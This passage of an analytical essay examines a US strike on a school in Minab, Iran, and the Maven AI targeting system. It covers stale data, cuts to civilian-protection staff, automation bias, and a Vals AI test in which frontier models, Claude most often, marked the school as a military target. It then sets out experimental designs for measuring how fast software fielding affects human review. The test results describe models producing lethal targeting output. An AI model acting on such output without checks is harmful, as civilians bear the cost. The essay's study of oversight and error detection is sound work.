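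Without Maven, planners would have started from the same wrong entry. A former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades. Slower tools might have forced Central Command to strike fewer places on the first day, and the school might have escaped by luck, but nobody would have found the error.

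Some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about old or contradictory intelligence, officials told Bloomberg. It gave no such warning about Minab, and it is unclear why they expected one. If they had known they could not count on Maven for this, they would have had a reason to check the intelligence themselves, but no more time to do it. A warning from Maven would have been more likely to stop the strike, provided Maven had access to the evidence. Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, but the published accounts do not establish whether the system with the 2019 note was one of them.

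The department had also cut the staff who checked for civilians near targets. In 2022 it launched a programme that called for real-time maps of where civilians were and closer study of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Hegseth also cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at the direction of Congress. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cut stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that US forces must not strike.

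A full team might well have saved the school. Ten people would have had 100 targets each, but they could have started with buildings beside bases in towns and looked for civilians instead of confirming a military label. Current and former officials told Allam the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. But some of them may have been defending their own work, and the Minab entry stayed wrong throughout the programme's roughly three years. Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there.

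Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the Minab target. If five reviewers work independently and each has an even chance of spotting a mistake, all five will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If they all trust the same record, they could all miss it half the time, and a sixth reviewer who also trusts the record would not help. Confidence in the site's military status stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express, so having many reviewers probably gave little protection.

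### Human error or too much trust in AI?

In March, former military officials blamed people, not AI, for the strike, pointing to old data that people had compiled and fed into Maven (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, took a similar view. He had no inside knowledge, but he thought the missile had almost certainly hit the coordinates it was given, and that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

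Six months later, Pentagon investigators cited heavy dependence on AI, faulty intelligence and outdated images, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Hindustan Times. The bad data explains why the school was on the list, and reliance on Maven may explain why nobody removed it. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Maven supplied the wrong label, but it does not settle whether training or sales material had led staff to expect a warning. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. These tools suggest that some automatic checking was feasible, though they do not show that the earlier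 version was defective.

The UN mission blamed the strike on a decision to attack without adequate verification. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that US forces had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". That is a finding of recklessness, which is more serious than negligence. The report is not binding, and according to Shalev, the United States did not reply to three letters from the mission.

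The finding of recklessness is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account that reviewers were confident the site was military, because people who are sure of a target are not usually aware of a substantial risk that they are wrong. But commanders could have trusted this entry while knowing that their records were often out of date. Bryant's remark about the no-strike list suggests that some people at the Pentagon knew this.

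If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff overlooked a problem because the software had not flagged it. Most of the experiments on AI advice did not test this form of automation bias.

### The link to rapid fielding

The Minab strike is weak evidence about the speed of fielding. Project Maven began in 2017, and the wrong database entry was even older. Hegseth set his 30-day target for new models only 50 days before the strike, and arranging deliveries with vendors takes time. Maven's language-model functions are newer than the rest of the platform, but the published accounts do not link them to the choice of the school.

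The public record is much more about tempo. Officials blame a schedule that political leaders and commanders set, which would have put pressure on reviewers whatever software they used. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

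Wider casualty figures would not settle the question either. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that no evidence shows Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or made strikes more accurate, which undercuts its advocates' claims. But heavier bombing could explain the rise in deaths here too, so the fact that deaths rose after Maven was introduced cannot show that Maven caused them.

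Rapid fielding could still have contributed by causing the staff's mistaken belief about Maven. If many Central Command staff had received Maven, or a much-changed version of it, only weeks before the war, haste would plausibly explain their mistake. Training records and version logs could show when they received it. A test report would be stronger evidence if it showed that testers had noticed the missing check and the department had released the software anyway.

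The case also suggests that slow updates can be dangerous. The longest delay was the seven years in which the 2019 note did not reach the targeting staff. If the department had delivered corrections to its target data as quickly as it now wants to deliver new AI models, planners would probably have known about the school.

### What Central Command has changed

By late September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another account of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence, a category that would include a school's website, and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before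 a strike.

These changes bring Maven closer to what some staff had wrongly assumed it was. They could also lead staff to rely on it more. An analyst who sees no warning may treat the target as cleared, when Maven may just have had no evidence against it. Maven also cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst could reject a target because of a warning and leave the wrong entry in place for the next planner.

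*TARGETING OVERHAUL* gives no figures on how many outdated sites the new checks find or miss. Central Command could measure this by giving known schools an old military label in a training copy of the database and counting how many of them Maven flags. It would need to repeat the exercise often, because there were dozens of changes in under seven months.

There is less evidence that Central Command has rebuilt its civilian-protection team, which had lost nine people. Cooper told Congress that the command was working to improve its protection of civilians, and in October it held a symposium on the subject, according to The Straits Times, but neither step replaces the lost staff.

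### The Vals test

General-purpose AI models can also mistake the Minab school for a military target. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, reported this on 17 November in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). Researchers showed models satellite images of the area and asked them to mark military targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the images were public, dated from 2024 and 2025, and showed a wall separating the school from the base. Some requests limited the models to three targets. The researchers counted the school as marked if a model drew a box over the building or placed a point inside its outline.

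Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials (69 per cent), more often than any other model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is about 51 to 82 per cent. OpenAI's models never marked the school under ordinary instructions, according to Știrile ProTV. If each OpenAI model also had 32 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent by the 3/n rule. All of these figures come from one site and a few images, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the models would mistake other schools for targets.

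The test also cannot show that AI picked out the school in February. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, almost seven months after the strike. Vals AI did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real US military workflows. An Anthropic spokesperson said in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* that the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real operation, and that the uses in the test broke the company's rules.

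The models had recent images, whereas the planners at Central Command reportedly had a wrong database entry and, by some accounts, old images.

The test is more relevant to Central Command's remedy. If analysts ask an AI model whether a building is civilian, recent images may not be enough, because a model can be shown a walled-off school and still treat it as part of the base. However, the researchers asked the models to find targets, whereas an analyst checking a target would ask whether a particular building might be a school. A model that is bad at finding targets could be much better at checking them.

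The gap between Claude and OpenAI's models also matters when software is updated often. In March the administration was already replacing Claude with rival models on its networks, according to The Washington Post. Switching models could make a check on civilian buildings much better or much worse while the analyst's screen looks the same.

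## What evidence would separate fielding speed from other causes?

A compressed schedule, a wrong database entry and deep staff cuts coincided in the Minab strike, so we cannot tell from that case alone how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of fielding speed, investigators need to compare cases that differ in speed but not in the other causes. Such comparisons are hard to find in the military, but researchers have argued for years over a civilian one based on US deadlines for approving new drugs.

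### The causal claim

The claim to test is that faster fielding lowers the share of errors that operators catch in review, or lengthens the detection lag, when tempo, data quality, staffing and the task stay the same.

Rapid fielding could weaken operator review without weakening failure detection, or the reverse. For example, frequent updates might make reviewers worse at catching errors, while the extra attention around each release helps engineers recognise faults sooner.

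The effect of fielding speed on review is the difference between the catch rate a unit would have over six months with a new software version every 30 days and the rate it would have over the same six months with a single version. Nobody can observe both, so every study needs a substitute for the catch rate it can't observe.

Faster fielding could weaken review by leaving more faults in the software, by giving instructors and reviewers less time to learn each version's mistakes, or by sending reviewers more outputs than they can check. It could either lengthen or shorten detection lag, because each version collects fewer reports but contains fewer changes to search.

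Review time can still vary when an analyst holds staffing and tempo fixed. If a new version sends the same reviewers twice as many outputs, they have half as long for each, and that is part of the harm the release causes. An analyst who compared only reviewers with equal time per output would leave this harm out of the result. Holding tempo fixed does not create the same problem, because tempo does not depend on the software.

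### Causes that travel with speed

Urgency is the most obvious confounder, and it affects drug regulation as well as war. The FDA gives a faster "priority" review to drugs that treat serious conditions and improve greatly on existing treatments. FDA researchers Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that priority drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems after approval. But RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, noted in its account of the study that doctors accept more risk from a drug for a serious illness. The same drugs might have had just as many problems after a slower review.

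The FDA also grants accelerated approval to some drugs for life-threatening conditions, mostly cancers. This approval can be based on a surrogate marker, an early measurement that stands in for a benefit such as longer survival. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that drugs approved through faster routes need safety action more often after approval. But these drugs are also approved on less evidence and given to sicker patients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

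Novelty and complexity are also confounders. Officials tend to put new and complex systems on the fastest fielding routes, and a program that interprets intelligence reports would probably fail more often than a simple database on any schedule.

At the Pentagon, the effects of staff cuts are especially hard to separate from those of faster fielding, because the same leaders ordered both within eight months. Evidence from programmes that sped up but kept their testers would help to separate them.

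Bad data confounds the comparison only if it tends to accompany fast fielding. The two might coincide because a unit that suddenly goes to war may install new software in the same week that it opens target files nobody has checked for years.

### Why counting failures can mislead

The number of recorded failures rises with use and with better reporting, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a tool fails once in 1,000 uses all year. In January, people use it 10,000 times and report one in ten failures, so the record shows one failure. By September, use has doubled and publicity has led people to report four in ten failures, so the record shows eight, eight times as many as in January.

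Something similar happened with drugs in Canada, where reports of harmful reactions rose from 4,663 in 1998 to 41,923 in 2011 while retail prescriptions only doubled, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. Reports per prescription therefore more than quadrupled, but the share of new drugs that regulators or companies eventually withdrew did not change. The study suggests that checks before approval may have become less strict while monitoring improved. Stricter checks are at least as plausible, because if better monitoring catches a larger share of dangerous drugs and withdrawals stay level, fewer dangerous drugs may be getting approved. According to the study, only internal documents from Health Canada, the regulator, could settle the question.

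*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found that drugs in the United States with more prescriptions soon after launch were more likely to receive a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety warning. One likely reason is that doctors have more chances to notice a rare harm when more patients take the drug. Weak reporting makes problems harder to detect, as with the F-35's unreported restarts. If a commander punishes recorded errors, people may report fewer of them while making just as many.

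Detection lags also look misleadingly short for recent versions, because a version released last month cannot yet have a lag of a year. Healio (2017), a medical news outlet, reported that among new drugs with a later safety event, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. A quarter of those drugs had their first event within about 2.5 years, so a study that stopped then would have missed the other three-quarters. Analysts can reduce this bias by following every version for the same length of time, even after units have replaced it.

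Seeded errors avoid much of the reporting problem, because the catch rate they give does not depend on whether anybody files a report.

### What each explanation predicts

Each cause should also leave a different pattern in the share of errors that reviewers miss.

| Explanation | As a version gets older | With more experienced operators | With a heavier workload | With older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
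| Fast fielding | Falls, then jumps at the next update | Falls mainly with experience of the current version | Jumps at updates even when the workload is light | No clear change |
| High tempo | No clear change | Falls somewhat | Rises steeply | No clear change |
| Bad data | No clear change | Falls little if everyone trusts the same record | Rises if nobody has time to check other sources | Rises |
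| Staff cuts | Rises after the cuts, in old and new versions alike | Falls, so losing veterans raises it | Rises as fewer people share the work | Rises if nobody refreshes the records |
| New, complex system | Falls slowly across several versions | Falls with experience of any version | Probably rises | No clear change |
| More use or better reporting | Share missed stays the same, but recorded failures rise | Share missed may fall, while recorded failures may rise | Recorded failures rise with use | No clear change |

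The best evidence that fast fielding causes operators to miss errors would be a jump in missed errors after each update in units with a light workload and fresh data, because none of the other explanations predicts that.

A unit that updates every 30 days never runs a version older than 30 days, so measuring the effect of version age requires other units that keep the same version longer. Units may also drop bad versions early, which makes the remaining old versions look better than they would otherwise. Comparing the same version in its first and sixth months avoids this bias.

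Fast fielding can also produce the workload pattern if a new version gives reviewers more outputs than they can review carefully. Analysts would then need to know whether the extra outputs came from the software or from a commander who asked for more.

### Randomised review time with seeded errors

Investigators could test the effects of short checks and unfamiliar tools in one experiment. They would plant mistakes in recorded cases and randomly give reviewers two or ten minutes to check each case. They would also randomly assign each reviewer to a version of the tool they had used for six months or one they had just received. Each version should be familiar to half the reviewers and new to the other half. Otherwise, if mistakes were easier to spot in the familiar version, investigators could wrongly credit the reviewers' experience.

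The number of seeded errors determines what such an experiment can detect. If the two groups have catch rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To tell a catch rate of 90 per cent from one of 80, investigators need

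n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196

or 196 seeded errors in each group. Telling 90 per cent from 85 takes about 680. Finding out whether a short check does more harm with a new tool than with a familiar one is harder still. If the extra harm is ten percentage points, investigators need about 390 seeded errors in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,570 in all.

These totals assume that every catch is independent, but one careless reviewer may miss many errors. If each reviewer sees 20 seeded errors and differences between reviewers account for 5 per cent of the variation in results, the number needed rises from 196 to about 380, a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95.

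Seeded errors also have to be rare, or reviewers will become unusually alert. If one output in 100 contains a seeded error, each group must review 19,600 outputs to encounter 196 errors. A unit that checks 1,000 outputs a day, split between two groups, would need about 39 days, which is too long if the software version is replaced after 30.

Even in a large experiment, reviewers who know they are taking part may try harder than usual, and planted mistakes may not resemble the tool's own. The experiment also measures the catch rate but not the detection lag. Investigators could measure the lag by planting a recurring fault in a long exercise, such as always misreading one kind of building, and timing how long staff take to recognise the pattern, but each fault would yield only one measurement.

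### Introducing a tool in random order

An experiment on recorded cases leaves out fear, orders and real consequences. A military could get closer to normal use by introducing a tool, or a faster update schedule, to its units in random order. Each month, two of 12 units might switch to 30-day updates, and analysts would compare the units that had switched with those still waiting. Both groups would be observed over the same period, and no commander could choose the best-prepared units to go first. The children's hospital in Pittsburgh could have converted its wards this way.

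Commanders may object to making a unit wait for a tool it needs. The objection is weaker when trainers can't reach every unit at once, because some units have to wait anyway. But if fighting reaches one unit and its commander moves it to the front of the queue, the order in which units get the tool is no longer random.

The number of units limits how strong the trial's evidence can be, however many outputs each unit checks. If six of 12 units switch first, there are 924 ways to choose them, so chance alone would give those six the six highest rates of missed errors only once in 924 draws. With four units, there are six ways to choose two, so even the clearest possible result would occur by chance once in six draws.

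Soldiers also move between units and share tips, which makes the groups more alike and can hide a real effect. A test of fielding speed must give every unit the tool and vary how often it changes, because a trial that gives the tool to only some units measures the effect of having it.

### Comparing early and late adopters

Most militaries will not draw lots, so analysts will usually have to compare units that chose their own schedules or followed orders. They can reduce the problem by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose the fast-fielding units miss 10 per cent of seeded errors before the faster schedule begins and 18 per cent afterwards. Over the same period, the rate in other units rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The estimated effect is

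(18 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 3 percentage points

The estimate assumes that the fast units would have had the same five-point rise as the other units anyway, perhaps because the war intensified. It therefore attributes only the remaining three points of their eight-point rise to fielding speed.

Comparing changes in fast-fielding and slower-fielding units isolates the effect of fielding speed only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Suppose the share of failures that operators missed rose three percentage points more in the fast units. If those units also saw heavier fighting, and that alone added three points, fielding speed had no effect. If they received better training, the real effect could be larger than three points. Analysts can check whether the groups' rates changed by similar amounts in earlier months, but that doesn't guarantee they would have continued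 to do so in a war.

Anyone comparing the groups must also choose whether to measure a change in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. Suppose missed errors rise from 12 to 18 per cent in one group and from 8 to 12 per cent in another. The first rate has risen by six points and the second by four, but both have risen by half. The main example avoids this problem by starting both groups at 10 per cent, but real units rarely start at the same rate.

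A three-point effect is also hard to detect. If each of the four percentages were based on 200 seeded errors, the 95 per cent interval for the effect would run from about −6 to +12 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, investigators would need about 4,000 seeded errors in each group in each period, or 16,000 in all.

### New drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The FDA had to decide 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. Priority drugs had a deadline of six months, and most others had 12 months, later cut to ten. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suspected that officials rushed the last reviews before a deadline. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, he and two colleagues reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved near their deadline later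 had severe safety problems (boxed warnings or withdrawals from the market), compared with 3 per cent of other drugs.

The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said the FDA's own records had also missed warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings, about enough to raise the second rate from 3 to 5 per cent. The corrected gap of ten points has a 95 per cent interval of roughly two to 18, so the link remains, but a handful of drugs could change its size considerably.

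A later, longer analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by showing that the deadlines affected when officials acted. For priority drugs, the monthly chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. When the deadline for other drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the surge in approvals moved with it. This is strong evidence that the deadline caused the surge, because few other causes would have shifted by the same two months.

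The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors, are about 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32, respectively. The second interval is so wide because withdrawals are rare.

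Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline, which would make late approvals look dangerous even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching late approvals with similar drugs. They also compared the late approvals with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and this second comparison gave similar results. But they could match drugs only on recorded characteristics, such as novelty, and conceded that no such study can rule out unrecorded differences.

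FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed in *Time Enough for Safety*, saying that the 2012 analysis still contained clear errors and left out obvious confounders. After correcting the data and adding those factors, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. They were defending their own agency, but Carpenter's earlier corrections lend some support to their complaint about the data. But their analysis may have missed a real effect because there were so few withdrawals to count.

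A separate team led by Downing examined 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), they reported that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent after approvals near a deadline (95 per cent interval 1.19 to 3.05). Many of these drugs were approved during the period that Carpenter studied, so the support is only partly independent.

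Downing's team also found that safety events were less than half as frequent when the review took under 200 days, which makes it hard to blame speed itself. A reviewer who finishes early may have had a straightforward drug, while one who approves on the last day may have run out of time. The same could be true of software testing. A version that passes every test in 20 days may be safer than one that officials release on day 30 with tests unfinished. In that case, researchers who recorded only the number of days would mistake the safer version for the riskier one.

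Begosh and colleagues, who included the FDA's Nardinelli, compared all drugs before and after 1992 and found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings. This does not settle whether deadlines caused harm, because the 1992 law also brought the FDA money for more staff, which could have offset some of that harm.

Approval dates can help separate deadline pressure from differences between drugs. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approved 18.64 per cent of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also surged before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. Because a drug's chemistry doesn't depend on local holidays, these surges suggest that officials were trying to finish pending reviews before the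 holiday or the end of the year.

In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved before these informal deadlines later had more reported side effects, and in the American data also more deaths. The researchers adjusted for the disease and the year, and found no sign that companies had timed their applications to take advantage of the deadlines or that December drugs were more novel. The results still depend on reports, which rise when more people take a drug, although one American analysis adjusted for use. The estimate that rushed reviews caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year is very rough, and it leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

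These studies make it likely that working against a deadline harms drug safety, but they don't establish by how much. Even a precise estimate would not apply to military AI, because a military unit may change its model every month, while the FDA approves a drug once.

### Would the skipped test have caught the fault?

Investigators can also work backwards from each failure. They would restore the exact software version, identify the test that was skipped to meet the schedule, and have testers who do not know what went wrong run it. If the fault never appears, skipping the test probably did not cause the failure. A day-long run would very likely have exposed the Patriot's clock error. A longer trial of Maven would probably not have revealed the wrong entry for Minab unless the testers had deliberately included outdated records.

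Investigators will often have to estimate the probability that a skipped test would have revealed a fault. A test of 3,000 cases has only a 26 per cent chance of revealing a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 uses. Suppose investigators study three incidents and estimate that the skipped tests had chances of 26, 90 and 0 per cent of revealing the faults. Running all three tests would have exposed 1.16 of the faults on average, so haste in testing explains a little over a third of the incidents.

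Hindsight inflates estimates of how likely a skipped test was to catch a fault, because anyone who knows about the fault can design a test to find it. Investigators should therefore base the estimate on the test plan that existed before the failure. They should also examine failures in systems that went through the full process. If thorough testing missed similar faults in those systems, the skipped test would have been less useful than it seems.

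Even a complete review may not reveal what will go wrong. In a 2017 study of drug warnings and withdrawals, Schick and colleagues found that most of the easily measured information in FDA reviews did not predict later safety problems. They concluded that these problems might be unavoidable with the data reviewers have. If so, another month with the same files would have helped little, and only new trials or wider use would have revealed the danger. But the study does not prove that extra time is useless, because a careful reviewer may notice details that are hard to quantify, such as an unexplained illness in one patient.

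This method also leaves out the harm that waiting causes. A tool that fails once after a hurried release may already have prevented several deaths that would have occurred during a six-month delay.

### The records a unit or hospital would need

Records of how long each target stayed open would show whether reviewers had less time, but not why. To separate the causes, a military unit or hospital would need to start keeping more kinds of records before it speeds up its updates, because otherwise it would have no baseline.

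| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Planned and actual installation date of each version, by unit or ward | How fast fielding really was |
| Tests planned, finished and waived before release | Whether a quick release was also an incomplete one |
| Each operator's training and hours on the current version | Whether the tool was new to an otherwise experienced person |
| Decisions required per hour, outputs received and reviewers on duty | Whether extra work came from events or from the software |
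| Age and source of the data behind each output | Whether the tool or its data was wrong |
| Every seeded error and the reviewer's response | The catch rate, without relying on voluntary reports |
| Results of a random check of approved and rejected outputs | The real error rate, including errors nobody reported |
| Dates of the first harm, first report, recognition and last repair | Detection lag and correction lag |

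The random check takes the most work, because somebody has to establish the right answer. A hospital can often establish it from a patient's later test results. A targeting unit may never be able to inspect the building it struck, and it will have even less evidence about targets it rejected.

The unit also needs an archived copy of each version and its settings, or investigators can't go back and run a test that was skipped. If a commercial AI model runs on the vendor's computers, the contract would have to require the vendor to keep old versions available.

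A military unit would rightly keep much of this secret, because an enemy who learned that the current version mistakes water tankers for missile launchers could use tankers as decoys. Catch rates for a whole command, published after a six-month delay and without details of the targets, would reveal far less. GAO or another outside auditor with security clearance could check the raw records. The auditor should receive the analysis plan before the results come in, so that the department cannot choose the comparison that makes its schedule look safe.

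Hospitals have to protect patients' privacy, but they can remove names and pool results across many sites. Software vendors in both settings may resist disclosure for commercial reasons. In the drug dispute, the FDA could find Carpenter's mistakes because it had its own records, and he later put his raw data online. If the Pentagon alone held the logs, outsiders could not find a similar mistake in its figures.
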